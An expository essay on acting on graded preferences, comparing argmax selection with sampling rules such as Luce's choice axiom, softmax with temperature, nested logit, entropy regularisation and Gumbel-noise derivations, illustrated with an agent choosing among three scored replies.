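# Sampling in Proportion to Preference or Choosing the Best: How to Act on Graded Preferences

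## Graded preferences and two ways of acting on them

A graded preference is a preference that has a strength. A traveller might slightly prefer the train to the bus and greatly prefer both to driving. An agent with graded preferences can give each option a numerical score for how strongly it favours that option. Decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose, mostly deals with agents who take the option with the highest score. This is called argmax selection, and the only addition it needs is a rule for breaking ties. In a rival approach, the agent chooses at random, with higher-scoring options more likely to be chosen.

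Suppose an agent has drafted three replies to a message and has to send one. It scores reply A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. Under argmax selection, it sends A every time the same message comes in. Under a sampling rule, it may well send A most often, but it sometimes sends B and, with some rules, occasionally C. Sampling rules differ in how they turn scores into probabilities. Luce's rule makes the probabilities proportional to the scores, while softmax makes them proportional to an exponential of the scores. Under any of these rules, the agent will sometimes send a reply that it rates lower than another it could have sent.

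A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action. Argmax selection is the policy that gives A a probability of 1. A sampling policy might give A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected value of a quantity is the average of the values it might take, with each value weighted by its probability. The sampling policy has an expected score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.5, against 2 for argmax. The difference, 0.5, is the sampling policy's shortfall, which is the best action's score minus the policy's expected score. Argmax has a shortfall of zero, and any policy that gives B or C a positive probability has a shortfall above zero. A defender of sampling has to accept this arithmetic but can still dispute whether the shortfall measures a real loss, which depends on what the scores 2, 1 and 0 stand for.

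### What a grade can mean

In economics and much of philosophy, the score is a utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes the usual way of measuring it, which Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. The method treats each act as a lottery over its possible consequences and sets the act's utility equal to the lottery's expected utility. For the three replies, one could fix C at 0 and A at 2, then ask the agent which gamble between A and C would be as good as getting B for certain. If the answer is a fair coin flip, B is worth 1. If it is a gamble with a 90% chance of A, B is worth 1.8. On this reading, the scores already reflect everything the agent cares about in the outcome, including its attitude to risk, so a shortfall of 0.5 is a loss by the agent's own standard. Any argument for sampling must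 then rest on something other than the scores, such as the possibility that the agent has them wrong.

That possibility matters in practice when the scores come from a reward model, a learned function that estimates how good an action or an output is. If the model gives A a 2 where a careful reader would give it 0.5, an agent that follows argmax sends the wrong reply every time, even though the shortfall computed from the model's scores is zero.

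A grade can also be a fuzzy degree of preference, a number between 0 and 1. In *Social Choice with Fuzzy Preferences*, Barrett and Salles assign such a number to an ordered pair of options and allow two interpretations of it: how intensely one prefers the first to the second, or how true it is that one prefers it. Their example is a listener with two recordings of Beethoven's Grosse Fuge, who to some extent prefers the Berg Quartet for its energy and to some extent prefers the Juilliard for its poetry. Both numbers can be positive, and they need not add up to 1. A degree of 0.6 for A over B is therefore not itself a 60% probability, and anyone who wants to sample from fuzzy preferences has to justify a way of converting degrees into probabilities. Barrett and Salles also report an objection from the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who finds it artificial to assign precise numbers to vague judgements.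 One remedy they discuss is to replace the numbers with ordered words such as "a little", "mildly" and "much". These words can rank strengths of preference but don't provide the proportions needed for sampling.

Strengths of preference between pairs of actions may also fail to reduce to one score per action. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter give an example in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*. They use regret theory, in which the strength of a preference depends on how the two options' payoffs compare in every state of the world. Option x pays $5 with probability 0.2 and $2 otherwise, option y pays $4 with probability 0.7 and $1 otherwise, and option z pays $3 for certain. Under the version of the theory they work through, the agent prefers y to x with a strength of 3.5, x to z with a strength of 0.8, and z to y with a strength of 1.7. Every comparison has a definite strength,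 but the preferences form a cycle, so argmax has no top option to pick. The choice between argmax and sampling over scores arises only for agents whose preferences don't form such a cycle.

A grade might also be the probability that an action is the best one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would then mean probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. An agent that always sends A sends the best reply with probability 2/3. Sampling in proportion to the grades lowers this to (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, so this reading gives no obvious reason to sample for a single message. Over many messages there could be a reason, because sending B occasionally may show whether it is the better reply. These grades also don't measure how much is at stake, since a reply that is probably the best may be dreadful when it isn't.

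Another reading turns the grades into a headcount. Two people in three favour A, one favours B and nobody favours C. Each of them may be entirely firm, with no weak or partial preference anywhere in the group. He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, point out that researchers use one and the same number in both ways. In the econometrics of demand it is the proportion of consumers who prefer one option to another, while in psychology and experimental economics it is the probability that a single individual picks that option. The two call for different arguments. If the grades count people, argmax gives the majority its way every time and a proportional draw gives the minority its way one time in three, which someone could defend as fair. A single agent with a utility of 1 for B has no minority inside it with a claim to a turn, or at least it would take an argument to show that it has. (Some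 moral philosophers hold that acts can be right to a degree, and on that view B might be partly right where it would otherwise just be second best.)

Finally, a theorist can infer the scores from an agent's choices. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) describes a definition of this kind that Gérard Debreu gave in 1958. It requires that the agent pick a over b more often than c over d exactly when the utility gap between a and b is larger than the gap between c and d. Such scores cannot justify sampling, because they only record how often the agent already chooses each option.

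Choice frequencies don't consistently reflect score differences. He and Natenzon discuss a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. The inmates picked the slightly larger one 85% of the time when the shapes were similar and 67% of the time when the shapes differed more, although the difference in area was the same. He and Natenzon therefore divide the difference in utility by a measure of how unlike the options are, and interpret the ratio as the strength of preference. On this account, two pairs of replies with the same gap in score could differ a good deal in strength of preference.

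### What the numbers have to measure

The meanings of the scores also differ in which arithmetic they allow. An ordinal scale conveys only order, so the agent could replace 2, 1 and 0 with 100, 1 and 0 and still express the same preferences. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of temperature, where 43 °C is as much hotter than 41 °C as 29 °C is than 27 °C. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change what the scores express. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so 12 metres is twice 6 metres. Changing the unit still preserves what the scores express, but shifting the zero does not.

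Here is what happens to the three replies when the agent rewrites its scores and then draws in proportion to them.

| Scores of A, B, C | Rewriting harmless on | Argmax sends | Chances under a proportional draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | (original) | A | 67%, 33%, 0% |
| 20, 10, 0 | ratio, interval and ordinal scales | A | 67%, 33%, 0% |
| 12, 11, 10 | interval and ordinal scales | A | 36%, 33%, 30% |
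| 100, 1, 0 | ordinal scales only | A | 99%, 1%, 0% |

Argmax gives the same answer in every row, so an agent that follows it needs only ordinal scores. A proportional draw needs a ratio scale. On an interval scale, adding 10 to every score leaves the preferences unchanged, yet it can take the agent from never sending C to sending it almost a third of the time. Softmax falls between the two because it depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 leaves its probabilities unchanged, but multiplying by 10 changes them unless the agent adjusts the temperature to match. The shortfall also requires at least an interval scale. For the policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.5 in the first row and 39.7 in the last, but neither figure is meaningful if the scores are merely ordinal.

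Proportional sampling needs a scale with a true zero, which makes it awkward to apply to utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most efforts to measure preferences have aimed at an interval scale, which has no true zero. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory is an exception because it requires a natural zero point. Headcounts and probabilities of being best do have a true zero, so sampling in proportion to them is at least well defined.

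### Deliberate sampling, ties and mistakes

An agent that sends reply A on Monday and reply B on Tuesday may have scored the two equally and broken the tie at random, rather than followed a sampling rule. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, give the simplest version, in which the agent picks each of the jointly best options with equal probability and never picks anything else. The shortfall is then zero, so this is a form of argmax. Their formal test for such behaviour depends only on which options have some chance of being picked, and they concede that it is crude. An agent that picks x over y 99% of the time passes the test, but instead of being indifferent, it more plausibly prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake or has a change of mood.

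Ok and Tserenjigmid distinguish ties from two other cases, indecision and experimentation. Suppose an agent flips a coin between A and B, flips a coin between A and C, and always takes B over C. No set of scores fits this pattern, because A would have to tie with both B and C while B beats C. This agent is undecided about how A compares with B and C. An experimenting agent, by contrast, knows which option it likes best but occasionally tries the others, choosing lower-ranked ones less often. Its choices can look just like those of a graded sampling rule.

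People also make more errors when the options' scores are close. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran three pre-registered experiments in which people chose between lotteries. In the first, they used 20 pairs of lotteries to estimate each participant's utilities and another 37 to test the prediction that people contradict themselves more when two options are nearly equal in utility. The prediction held. Someone who makes such errors chooses B more often when its score is close to A's, as a deliberate sampler does, but without intending to choose B.

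People sometimes randomise on purpose. In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) cite experimental subjects who changed their answers when they knowingly faced the same question three times in a row. They also cite applicants to German universities who had to submit several rankings at once, only one of which would count. A significant fraction submitted rankings that contradicted each other, with no strategic reason to do so. In their model, the agent chooses its favourite mixture of options, and it randomises because it prefers some mixture to any single option. An agent that maximises expected utility never has such a preference, so the model can explain deliberate randomising only where people depart from expected utility.

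Researchers dispute how much ordinary inconsistency comes from this source, and the newer evidence suggests not much. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues re-analysed the experiment with the repeated questions and found that its lottery pairs were either almost equal in utility or far apart, with none in between, which had hidden the effect of utility differences. In their own first experiment, participants could also choose to randomise outright at no cost, but how often they did so did not match the proportions in their repeated choices. The second experiment halved all the payoffs in some pairs, which brought the options closer together, and participants then asked for a coin flip more often. In the third experiment the coin flip cost money, and participants took it only 4.5% of the time; 165 of the 221 never paid for one. These findings concern how people choose between lotteries with modest payoffs,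 and they leave open what an agent has reason to do.

That second matter depends on the distinctions among ties, mistakes and deliberate draws. An agent that breaks a tie still sends a reply it rates as highly as any other. One that sends B by mistake violates its own policy, and the remedy is to make fewer mistakes. An agent that samples deliberately accepts in advance that its policy will sometimes lead it to send B, and perhaps C. This raises the questions of whether sampling is ever better than taking the highest-scoring action, and who is responsible when the draw selects C, the reply the agent itself rated worst.

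## Luce's rule: choosing in proportion to strength

The most literal way to act on a graded preference is to choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the total score. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave this rule its standard foundation in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. He started from a person's choice probabilities rather than from scores. He placed a condition on how those probabilities may change when the set of options changes, and proved that anyone who meets it chooses each option with probability proportional to a fixed weight.

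### From the choice axiom to the ratio rule

Luce's condition is called the choice axiom. Take a menu M, a smaller menu S that contains some of the same options, and an option x that appears in both. The axiom requires that

P(x, M) = P(x, S) × P(S, M).

Here P(x, M) is the probability that the agent chooses x from M, and P(S, M) is the probability that its choice from M is one of the options in S. The agent must be as likely to choose x directly from M as to first narrow the menu to S and then choose x from S. Suppose it has replies A and B and a new reply, D. It picks D from the full menu half the time, and when D is unavailable it picks A over B two times in three. The axiom then requires it to pick A from the full menu with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

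Luce also assumed positivity, meaning that in a choice between any two options, each has some chance of being chosen. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, prove that the axiom then gives every option some chance in larger menus too. If x had no chance in M, the axiom would give 0 = P(x, {x, y}) × [P(x, M) + P(y, M)] for any other option y in M. The first factor is positive, so y would have no chance either. No option in M could then be chosen, which is impossible because the agent must choose one.

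The ratio rule now follows in a few lines.

1. Let S contain only x and y. The axiom gives P(x, M) = P(x, S) × P(S, M) and P(y, M) = P(y, S) × P(S, M). Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(S, M), so the odds between x and y in M are the same as their odds when nothing else is available.
2. Pick any option r as a yardstick and give it a weight of 1. Let the weight v(x) of any other option be its odds against r in a choice between the two. In the menu {x, y, r}, the odds of x against y are then v(x)/v(y), and by step 1 they are the same in every menu.
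3. The probabilities in M stand in the same proportions as the weights and have to add up to 1. So P(x, M) is v(x) divided by the sum of the weights of all the options in M.

If we set B's weight to 1, the weights of A, B and D are 2, 1 and 3. If we set A's weight to 1 instead, they are 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and the choice probabilities stay the same. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, note that two sets of weights represent the same Luce rule only when one is a positive multiple of the other.

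The theorem guarantees that some weights exist, but they need not be the agent's scores. An agent that scores A at 2 and B at 1 could square its scores, use weights of 4 and 1, and still satisfy the axiom. Softmax, which uses exponentials of the scores as weights, satisfies it too. Sampling in proportion to the scores themselves therefore needs a justification beyond the choice axiom.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

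Step 1 of the derivation is the condition that the odds between two options do not change when other options join or leave the menu. Luce's readers call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. With only A and B available, the agent sends A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Adding D, with a weight of 3, halves these probabilities to 1/3 and 1/6, so the odds are still 2 to 1. IIA imposes no constraint when only two options exist, because there is no third one to add.

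Some familiar ways of randomising violate IIA. An ε-greedy agent, for example, might take its top-scoring reply 90% of the time and otherwise pick uniformly from the whole menu. With A and B available, it sends A 95% of the time and B 5%, so the odds are 19 to 1. If D is added with a score of 3, it becomes the top-scoring reply, and A and B each get about 3%. The odds between A and B are now even, although the agent has learned nothing new about either.

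An agent that chooses each option with the probability that the option is best can also violate IIA. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives an example. Option a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, and option b is independently worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. Option a is better in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the odds of choosing a over b are 3 to 1. Now add option c, which is certainly worth 3. It is the best option when a is worth 2 and b is worth 0, a case that a previously won even though a was worth only 2. That leaves a as the best in two combinations and b in one, so the odds fall to 2 to 1. If grades are probabilities of being best, then an agent that samples in proportion to them has to recalculate them for each menu, and its choices may not follow Luce's rule.

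IIA is practical for someone designing an agent because, as Pitis points out, they can add or remove actions without recalibrating the relative preferences among the rest. It is also easy to check in a system whose probabilities can be inspected, by holding two actions fixed, varying the others, and seeing whether the odds between the two change.

Testing IIA in people is much harder, because it concerns ratios of probabilities, and estimates of a ratio are unstable when the probability in the denominator is small. According to *On path independent stochastic choice* (Ahn, Echenique and Saito, 2017), Luce calculated that a reliable test would take several thousand observations. He suggested looking for them in psychophysics, where experimenters can ask for many quick judgements.

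### Where the zero lies

When the agent uses its scores of 2, 1 and 0 as weights, reply C gets a weight of 0, but Luce's theory requires positive weights. If the only options were C and another reply that also scored 0, the rule would give each a probability of 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent would need another way to choose between them.

The larger difficulty, which the comparison of scales brought out, is that adding 10 to every score makes the three probabilities almost equal. The shortfall, measured in the original scores, rises from 0.33 to 0.94. If the agent adds 1,000 instead, all three probabilities come within a tenth of a percentage point of one third. We can't use the choice axiom to tell which version is correct, because weights of 12, 11 and 10 also satisfy it. An agent using those weights keeps the odds between A and B at 12 to 11 in every menu, just as an agent using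 the original scores keeps them at 2 to 1.

Lowering all the scores causes worse problems. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1.5, so the rule assigns C a "probability" of −1/3. Subtracting 1 instead makes the total zero, so the rule divides by zero. If every score is negative, the rule gives valid probabilities, but worse replies get higher ones. For example, the agent sends two replies scored −1 and −5 with probabilities 1/6 and 5/6.

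The agent can avoid this problem by measuring every option from a fixed reference point, such as the value of sending no reply. Even on an interval scale, it is meaningful to say that A improves on silence by twice as much as B does, because that statement compares two differences. The agent can then use these improvements as weights and give zero probability to anything worse than silence. But the reference point must stay the same when the menu changes. If the agent measured from the worst reply on the menu, it would give A and B odds of 2 to 1 while C was available, but would always send A once C was gone, which violates IIA. The choice of reference point also determines which replies the agent can ever send, and the agent's preferences among the replies don't settle that choice.

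If an agent's scores are utilities on an interval scale, the agent must therefore either choose a zero point and justify it or convert the scores into weights another way.

### Near-duplicates

The best-known objection to Luce's rule applies even when nobody disputes the weights. Gérard Debreu raised it in 1960 in a review of Luce's book, and economists usually explain it with a red bus, a blue bus and a train. A traveller who is evenly torn between bus and train, and doesn't care about the colour of the bus, is equally likely to take either option in any pair. By Luce's rule the three weights must then be equal, so when all three options are available the traveller takes the train only a third of the time and a bus two-thirds of the time. But a second bus in another colour gives the traveller no reason to take the train less often.

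Gul and colleagues give a version with three buses. Offered the train and any one bus, the traveller picks the bus 60% of the time. With all four options available, the traveller still takes a bus 60% of the time, so each bus gets 20% and the train 40%. Each bus beats the train in a pair, yet the train is the most likely single choice from the full menu. Luce's rule can't reproduce this pattern, because the pairwise choices imply weights of 3 for each bus and 2 for the train. With those weights, the traveller would take one of the buses 9/11 of the time, or 82%, and the train 18%.

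The same thing happens with text. Pitis describes a language model choosing among 11 equally good candidate answers. Ten are paraphrases of one another and the eleventh says something different. Each candidate has a 1/11 chance of being chosen, so the model gives the paraphrased answer about 91% of the time and the distinct one about 9%. Ahn and colleagues observe that, with equal weights, a set's influence grows in proportion to the number of options in it. They also connect Debreu's problem to a discontinuity in the rule. Two answers that differ only by a comma count as two options and together get double weight, but they become one option with a single weight if the comma is removed, even though the menu has hardly changed.

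How bad this is depends on what the agent wants from sampling. In Pitis's example all the answers have the same score, so the shortfall is zero however the model divides the probability. Argmax selection with uniform tie-breaking would also produce the 91%. The rules come apart when the distinct answer is better. Suppose it has a score of 2 and each paraphrase a score of 1. Argmax gives the distinct answer every time, while Luce's rule gives it 2/12, or 17%. Anyone who can add paraphrases to the menu can push that figure as low as they like. (Duplication does no harm when it is even: if both answers came in ten phrasings, their shares would be what they were with one phrasing each.)

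Near-duplicates can also distort the scores. The usual method for training reward models on human comparisons between answers assumes IIA. Wanqiao Xu and colleagues (2023), whom Pitis cites, found that the resulting models systematically misrank answers when one category has many near-duplicates among the candidates.

### Nested logit and what it asks of the agent

The economist Daniel McFadden's nested logit model, from 1978, repairs the rule by sorting similar options into groups called nests. The agent first draws a nest and then draws an option within it in proportion to the options' weights. Pitis gives the formula for a nest's weight in exponential form. In terms of Luce's weights, it is the sum of the members' weights, with that sum raised to a power, λ, that is greater than 0 and at most 1. If λ is 1, nesting makes no difference. As λ falls, extra members add less to the nest's weight.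 The results below are for ten paraphrases in one nest and the distinct answer in another, with every candidate at a weight of 1.

| λ | Some paraphrase | The distinct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 44% |
| close to 0 | about 50% | about 50% |

IIA still holds within a nest, but not between nests. At λ = 0.5, a lone paraphrase and the distinct answer are equally likely. Adding nine more paraphrases makes the distinct answer about three times as likely as any one paraphrase. A low λ also flattens differences in quality. Under Luce's rule, an answer with a weight of 8 is chosen over a single rival with a weight of 1 about 89% of the time. When each sits in its own nest and λ is 0.1, this falls to 55%, unless the agent makes the weights more extreme to compensate.

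To use the model, an agent has to know which options belong in the same nest and how closely the options in each nest substitute for one another. It can't work out either from the scores. A politer version of reply A might be a paraphrase for one purpose and a different reply for another. Gul and colleagues make the same point about the buses, which aren't duplicates if the traveller cares about colour, however alike they are mechanically.

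Options can also overlap without being duplicates. In another of their examples, one airline flies to two destinations, a second flies only to the first destination and a third only to the other. A traveller who is indifferent between the destinations, and between airlines, picks the two-destination airline over either rival with probability 3/4. When all three are available, the traveller picks it with probability 1/2, whereas Luce's rule would require 3/5. Separate nests don't capture this, because the two-destination airline belongs with both of its rivals. Econometricians use cross-nested models, which allow overlapping groups, but the modeller still has to specify the groups.

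Gul and colleagues propose an alternative in which a person first draws an attribute, such as a destination, in proportion to its value, and then draws an option that has it. An observer with a rich enough record of choices can work out from the frequencies which attributes the person is using. But an agent that is still deciding how to choose has no such record to consult, because it hasn't yet settled how often to choose each option.

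### A canon of probabilistic rationality?

In 1977 Luce wrote that perhaps the greatest strength of his axiom was its use as a "canon of probabilistic rationality". He saw it as the probabilistic form of a principle that Kenneth Arrow had stated for choice without probabilities. When the agent always has a single favourite, Arrow's principle requires that removing options the agent would not have taken leaves its choice unchanged. Economists know Arrow's principle as a version of the weak axiom of revealed preference. The two conditions look alike, but Luce's concerns odds and Arrow's concerns which options an agent will accept, and for decades nobody had established exactly how they were related.

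Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues dropped the positivity assumption and proved that an agent satisfies the choice axiom exactly when its choices fit a two-stage description. In this description, the agent first keeps only the options that are best according to some complete and transitive preference, then applies Luce's rule to those. The second stage breaks ties consistently from menu to menu, so if some of the tied options drop out, the rest keep their relative probabilities.

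A zero probability behaves like a strict preference. Suppose the agent never chooses y when the only alternative is x. By the choice axiom, the probability of y in any larger menu that contains x is that zero multiplied by the probability of choosing either x or y, so the agent never chooses y while x is available. The theorem also rules out a pattern that might seem natural for graded preferences. An agent might waver between A and B because they are close, waver between B and C for the same reason, and always take A over C because the gap is wide. With all three on the menu, C has zero probability because A is available. But C has a positive chance against B alone, so by the axiom C can have zero probability only if B does too, and B can't because it has a positive chance against A. An agent that is certain about large gaps and samples over small ones may therefore break the choice axiom.

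The theorem gives Luce's description a precise sense and is presented as support for him, but it also changes what the weights appear to mean. Under the theorem, an agent that sends A with probability 2/3, sends B with probability 1/3 and never sends C prefers A and B to C and is indifferent between A and B. The weights 2 and 1 only break the tie. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that such weights may reflect past experience or mental associations that have no bearing on a rational assessment of the options, while Gul and colleagues read Luce's weights as measures of desirability. The choice probabilities fit both readings. But an agent that scored A above B before it drew knows that the two were not tied, and it sometimes takes the worse reply by its own ranking. Positivity, the requirement that every option have a chance, makes this unavoidable whenever the scores differ, and Cerreia-Vioglio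 and colleagues call it "unduly restrictive" for that sort of reason.

As a standard of rationality, the axiom requires choices to be consistent across menus. Argmax selection satisfies it if ties are broken evenly or by fixed weights. An agent that prefers A but gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 2 also satisfies it. The axiom gives no reason to sample when one option is better, and it doesn't require better options to be more likely to be chosen. Pitis, who uses IIA to prescribe how agents should choose, has to add that requirement as a separate condition.

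In 1959 Luce was trying to model how people choose. According to an appreciation of his work on Decision Science News, he intended the axiom as a simple theory with testable consequences, not as the correct theory of choice, and he deliberately left out the similarity between options. A traveller who ignores the colour of buses is evidence that such a descriptive model needs a term for similarity. Someone who adopts the axiom as a norm has to say that this traveller is choosing badly, and it is hard to see what the mistake would be.

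## Softmax and temperature

Softmax turns interval-scale scores into Luce weights without requiring the agent to choose a zero point. It uses an exponential of each score as the weight, so the agent chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(β × s(a)) / Σ exp(β × s(b)),

where s(a) is the score of a and the sum covers every action b on the menu. The positive number β is the inverse temperature, and 1/β is the temperature. This is Luce's rule applied to exp(β × score), so it satisfies IIA. Dividing one action's probability by another's cancels the sum, which leaves odds of exp(β × the difference in score). At β = 1, each extra point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

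At β = 1, the three replies, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, have weights of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Here are the resulting probabilities, along with those for a very low and a fairly high β.

| β | A | B | C | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.425 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |

As β approaches 0, the agent nearly ignores its scores and draws almost evenly from the menu. As β grows, its policy approaches argmax, with actions tied for the highest score sharing the probability equally.

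Adding 10 to every score does not change the probabilities. At β = 1 it multiplies each weight by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and this common factor cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. Scores can also be negative, because an exponential is always positive.

*On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) attributes the first appearance of the formula to Luce and the name, a blend of "soft" and "argmax", mostly to John Bridle. The formula has its roots in the Boltzmann distribution of statistical mechanics, which is where the word "temperature" comes from. A Boltzmann-rational policy is a softmax policy that scores each action by its expected long-run value, counting later outcomes as well as immediate ones.

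### Why an exponential

Any Luce rule with positive weights can be written as a softmax. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) states Luce's theorem this way, with the logarithms of the weights in the exponents. For example, an agent that uses weights of 2 and 1 follows softmax at β = 1 with scores of 0.69 and 0. Beyond the choice axiom, softmax requires these logarithms to be the agent's own scores multiplied by β.

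Pitis derives that requirement from two conditions. A higher score must mean a higher probability, and the odds between two actions must depend only on the difference in their scores. Let ψ(d) be the odds when the difference is d. The odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C, so if A scores one point more than B and B one point more than C, ψ(2) = ψ(1) × ψ(1). In general, ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂), and the only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials. The argument requires at least three actions, because with only two, many other functions of the difference would satisfy both conditions.

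An agent with ratio-scale scores has less reason to accept the second condition. It could weight each option by its score raised to a power, and a power of 1 gives the plain proportional draw. *Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) reports that no rule unaffected by a change of unit, such as the power rule, can guarantee a score within a fixed number of points of the best, and that no rule unaffected by a shift of the zero, such as softmax, can guarantee a fixed percentage of the best score. A percentage guarantee is of no use to an agent if only the differences between its scores are meaningful.

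### Average score plus entropy

Softmax also emerges as the solution to a maximisation problem. Entropy measures how spread out a policy is, and its formula is

H = −Σ P(a) × log P(a),

with natural logarithms. It is zero when one action is certain, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n actions are equally likely. Suppose the agent looks for the policy with the highest value of average score + H/β. Here is how four policies for the three replies compare at β = 1.

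| Policy | Average score | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Equal chances | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.10 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| Softmax | 1.58 | 0.83 | 2.41 |

No policy has a higher sum than the last one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't increase the sum. Adding a little probability to action a changes the sum at the rate s(a) − (log P(a) + 1)/β, so this rate must be the same for every action. Therefore log P(a) equals β × s(a) plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the softmax formula. Gao and Pavel obtain the same result and note that the maximiser is unique. The rate grows without limit as P(a) approaches zero, so the best policy gives every action some probability, however low its score.

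This derivation assumes that the agent will trade score for entropy at a fixed rate of 1/β points per unit, and that spread is measured by the standard entropy. Pitis tested a family of alternative measures, the Tsallis entropies, by fixing two actions' scores at 1 and 0 and redrawing the other actions' scores 500 times. The odds between the two actions stayed constant only with the standard entropy. With some of the other measures, the best policy never chooses low-scoring actions.

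The largest assumption in the mathematics is that spreading probability across options has value. An agent might accept this for several reasons, including protection against a badly chosen reward. An agent that cares only about its scores would give entropy zero weight and always choose the highest-scoring option (argmax).

In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2017) instead fix the average score a policy must reach and look for the most spread-out policy that reaches it. The answer again has the softmax form, and exactly one β fits the target. An agent that accepts a shortfall of 0.1 on the three replies would need a β of about 2.4. But the β that fits a given target changes with the menu, so an agent that recalculates β for each menu will not keep the odds between A and B constant.

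### Argmax with noisy scores

In another derivation, the agent multiplies each action's score by β, adds independent random noise to each result, and takes the action with the highest total. The noise follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model extreme values. A draw from this distribution falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)).

1. Let w(b) = exp(β × s(b)) be the softmax weight of action b, and suppose that a's total comes to t. Action b's total falls below t with probability exp(−w(b) × e^(−t)).
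2. Because the draws are independent, the probability that every rival falls below t is the product of these terms. That is exp(−e^(−t) × the sum of the rivals' weights).
3. The density of a's total at t is w(a) × e^(−t) × exp(−w(a) × e^(−t)). Multiplying this by the result of step 2 and integrating over all values of t gives w(a) divided by the sum of all the weights, which is the softmax probability.

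*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) gives an equivalent description as a race. If an average of eight students and two professors an hour arrive at a poster, independently and at random, the first arrival is a student with probability 0.8. For the replies at β = 1, the arrival rates would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the agent would send whichever reply arrived first.

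The noise has a standard deviation of 1.28/β score points. At β = 1, this is larger than the one-point gap between A and B, so B often overtakes A. At β = 5, it is about a quarter of a point, so B rarely overtakes A.

The derivation requires Gumbel-distributed noise that is independent across actions and has the same scale for each. The distribution matters because, according to Pitis, John Yellott proved in 1977 that no other independent, identically distributed noise satisfies IIA when there are three or more options.

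The assumption that noise is independent fails for near-duplicates. Ten paraphrases of one answer get ten separate noise draws, and the agent sends the one with the highest draw. But if the noise represents errors in judging an answer's quality, the ten should share most of their error, since a reader who overrates one will probably overrate them all.

Adding equal noise to every score is just as doubtful when the agent knows some scores better than others. In *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) study an agent that learns each action's score by averaging the rewards from trying it. Softmax adds as much noise to an average of a thousand trials as to an average of three. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead divide the noise on each action by the square root of its number of trials, which gives good guarantees on the reward lost while learning. The policy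 is then no longer softmax, and its probabilities have no simple formula.

Whether the shortfall is real also depends on what the noise represents. If it represents considerations that matter to the agent but that an observer can't see, the agent takes its best action every time, and the loss appears only in the observer's calculation. If it represents mistakes, the loss is real. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues imagine someone who has only a few seconds to look at several QR codes and pick one, and who earns a euro for each black square in it. Their model gives softmax probabilities, and the noise shrinks as the time increases, until the person reliably picks the best code. An agent that already has its scores and adds noise on purpose fits neither description, so it needs some other reason to add it.

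### What softmax costs

The entropy derivation leads quickly to a limit on the shortfall. Argmax gets the best score and has zero entropy. Softmax does at least as well on the sum of average score and H/β, so its average score can't fall below the best score by more than H/β. Since H is at most log n on a menu of n actions,

shortfall ≤ log(n)/β.

For the three replies at β = 1, the shortfall is 0.425 and the limit is 1.10. The bound can also guide the choice of β. Epasto and colleagues state a theorem, based on work by Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar, that an agent that sets β to log(n)/δ keeps its shortfall at or below δ whatever the scores are. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, the agent needs a β of about 11 for three actions and about 138 for a million.

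For particular scores, the actual shortfall is often far smaller than the bound. Doubling β from 5 to 10 halves the bound for the three replies, from 0.22 to 0.11, but the actual shortfall drops from 0.0068 to 0.00005. In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Müller and Cayci (2024) prove a similar result for sequences of decisions. For a fixed problem, the loss shrinks exponentially as β rises, whereas earlier estimates of it shrank only in proportion to 1/β.

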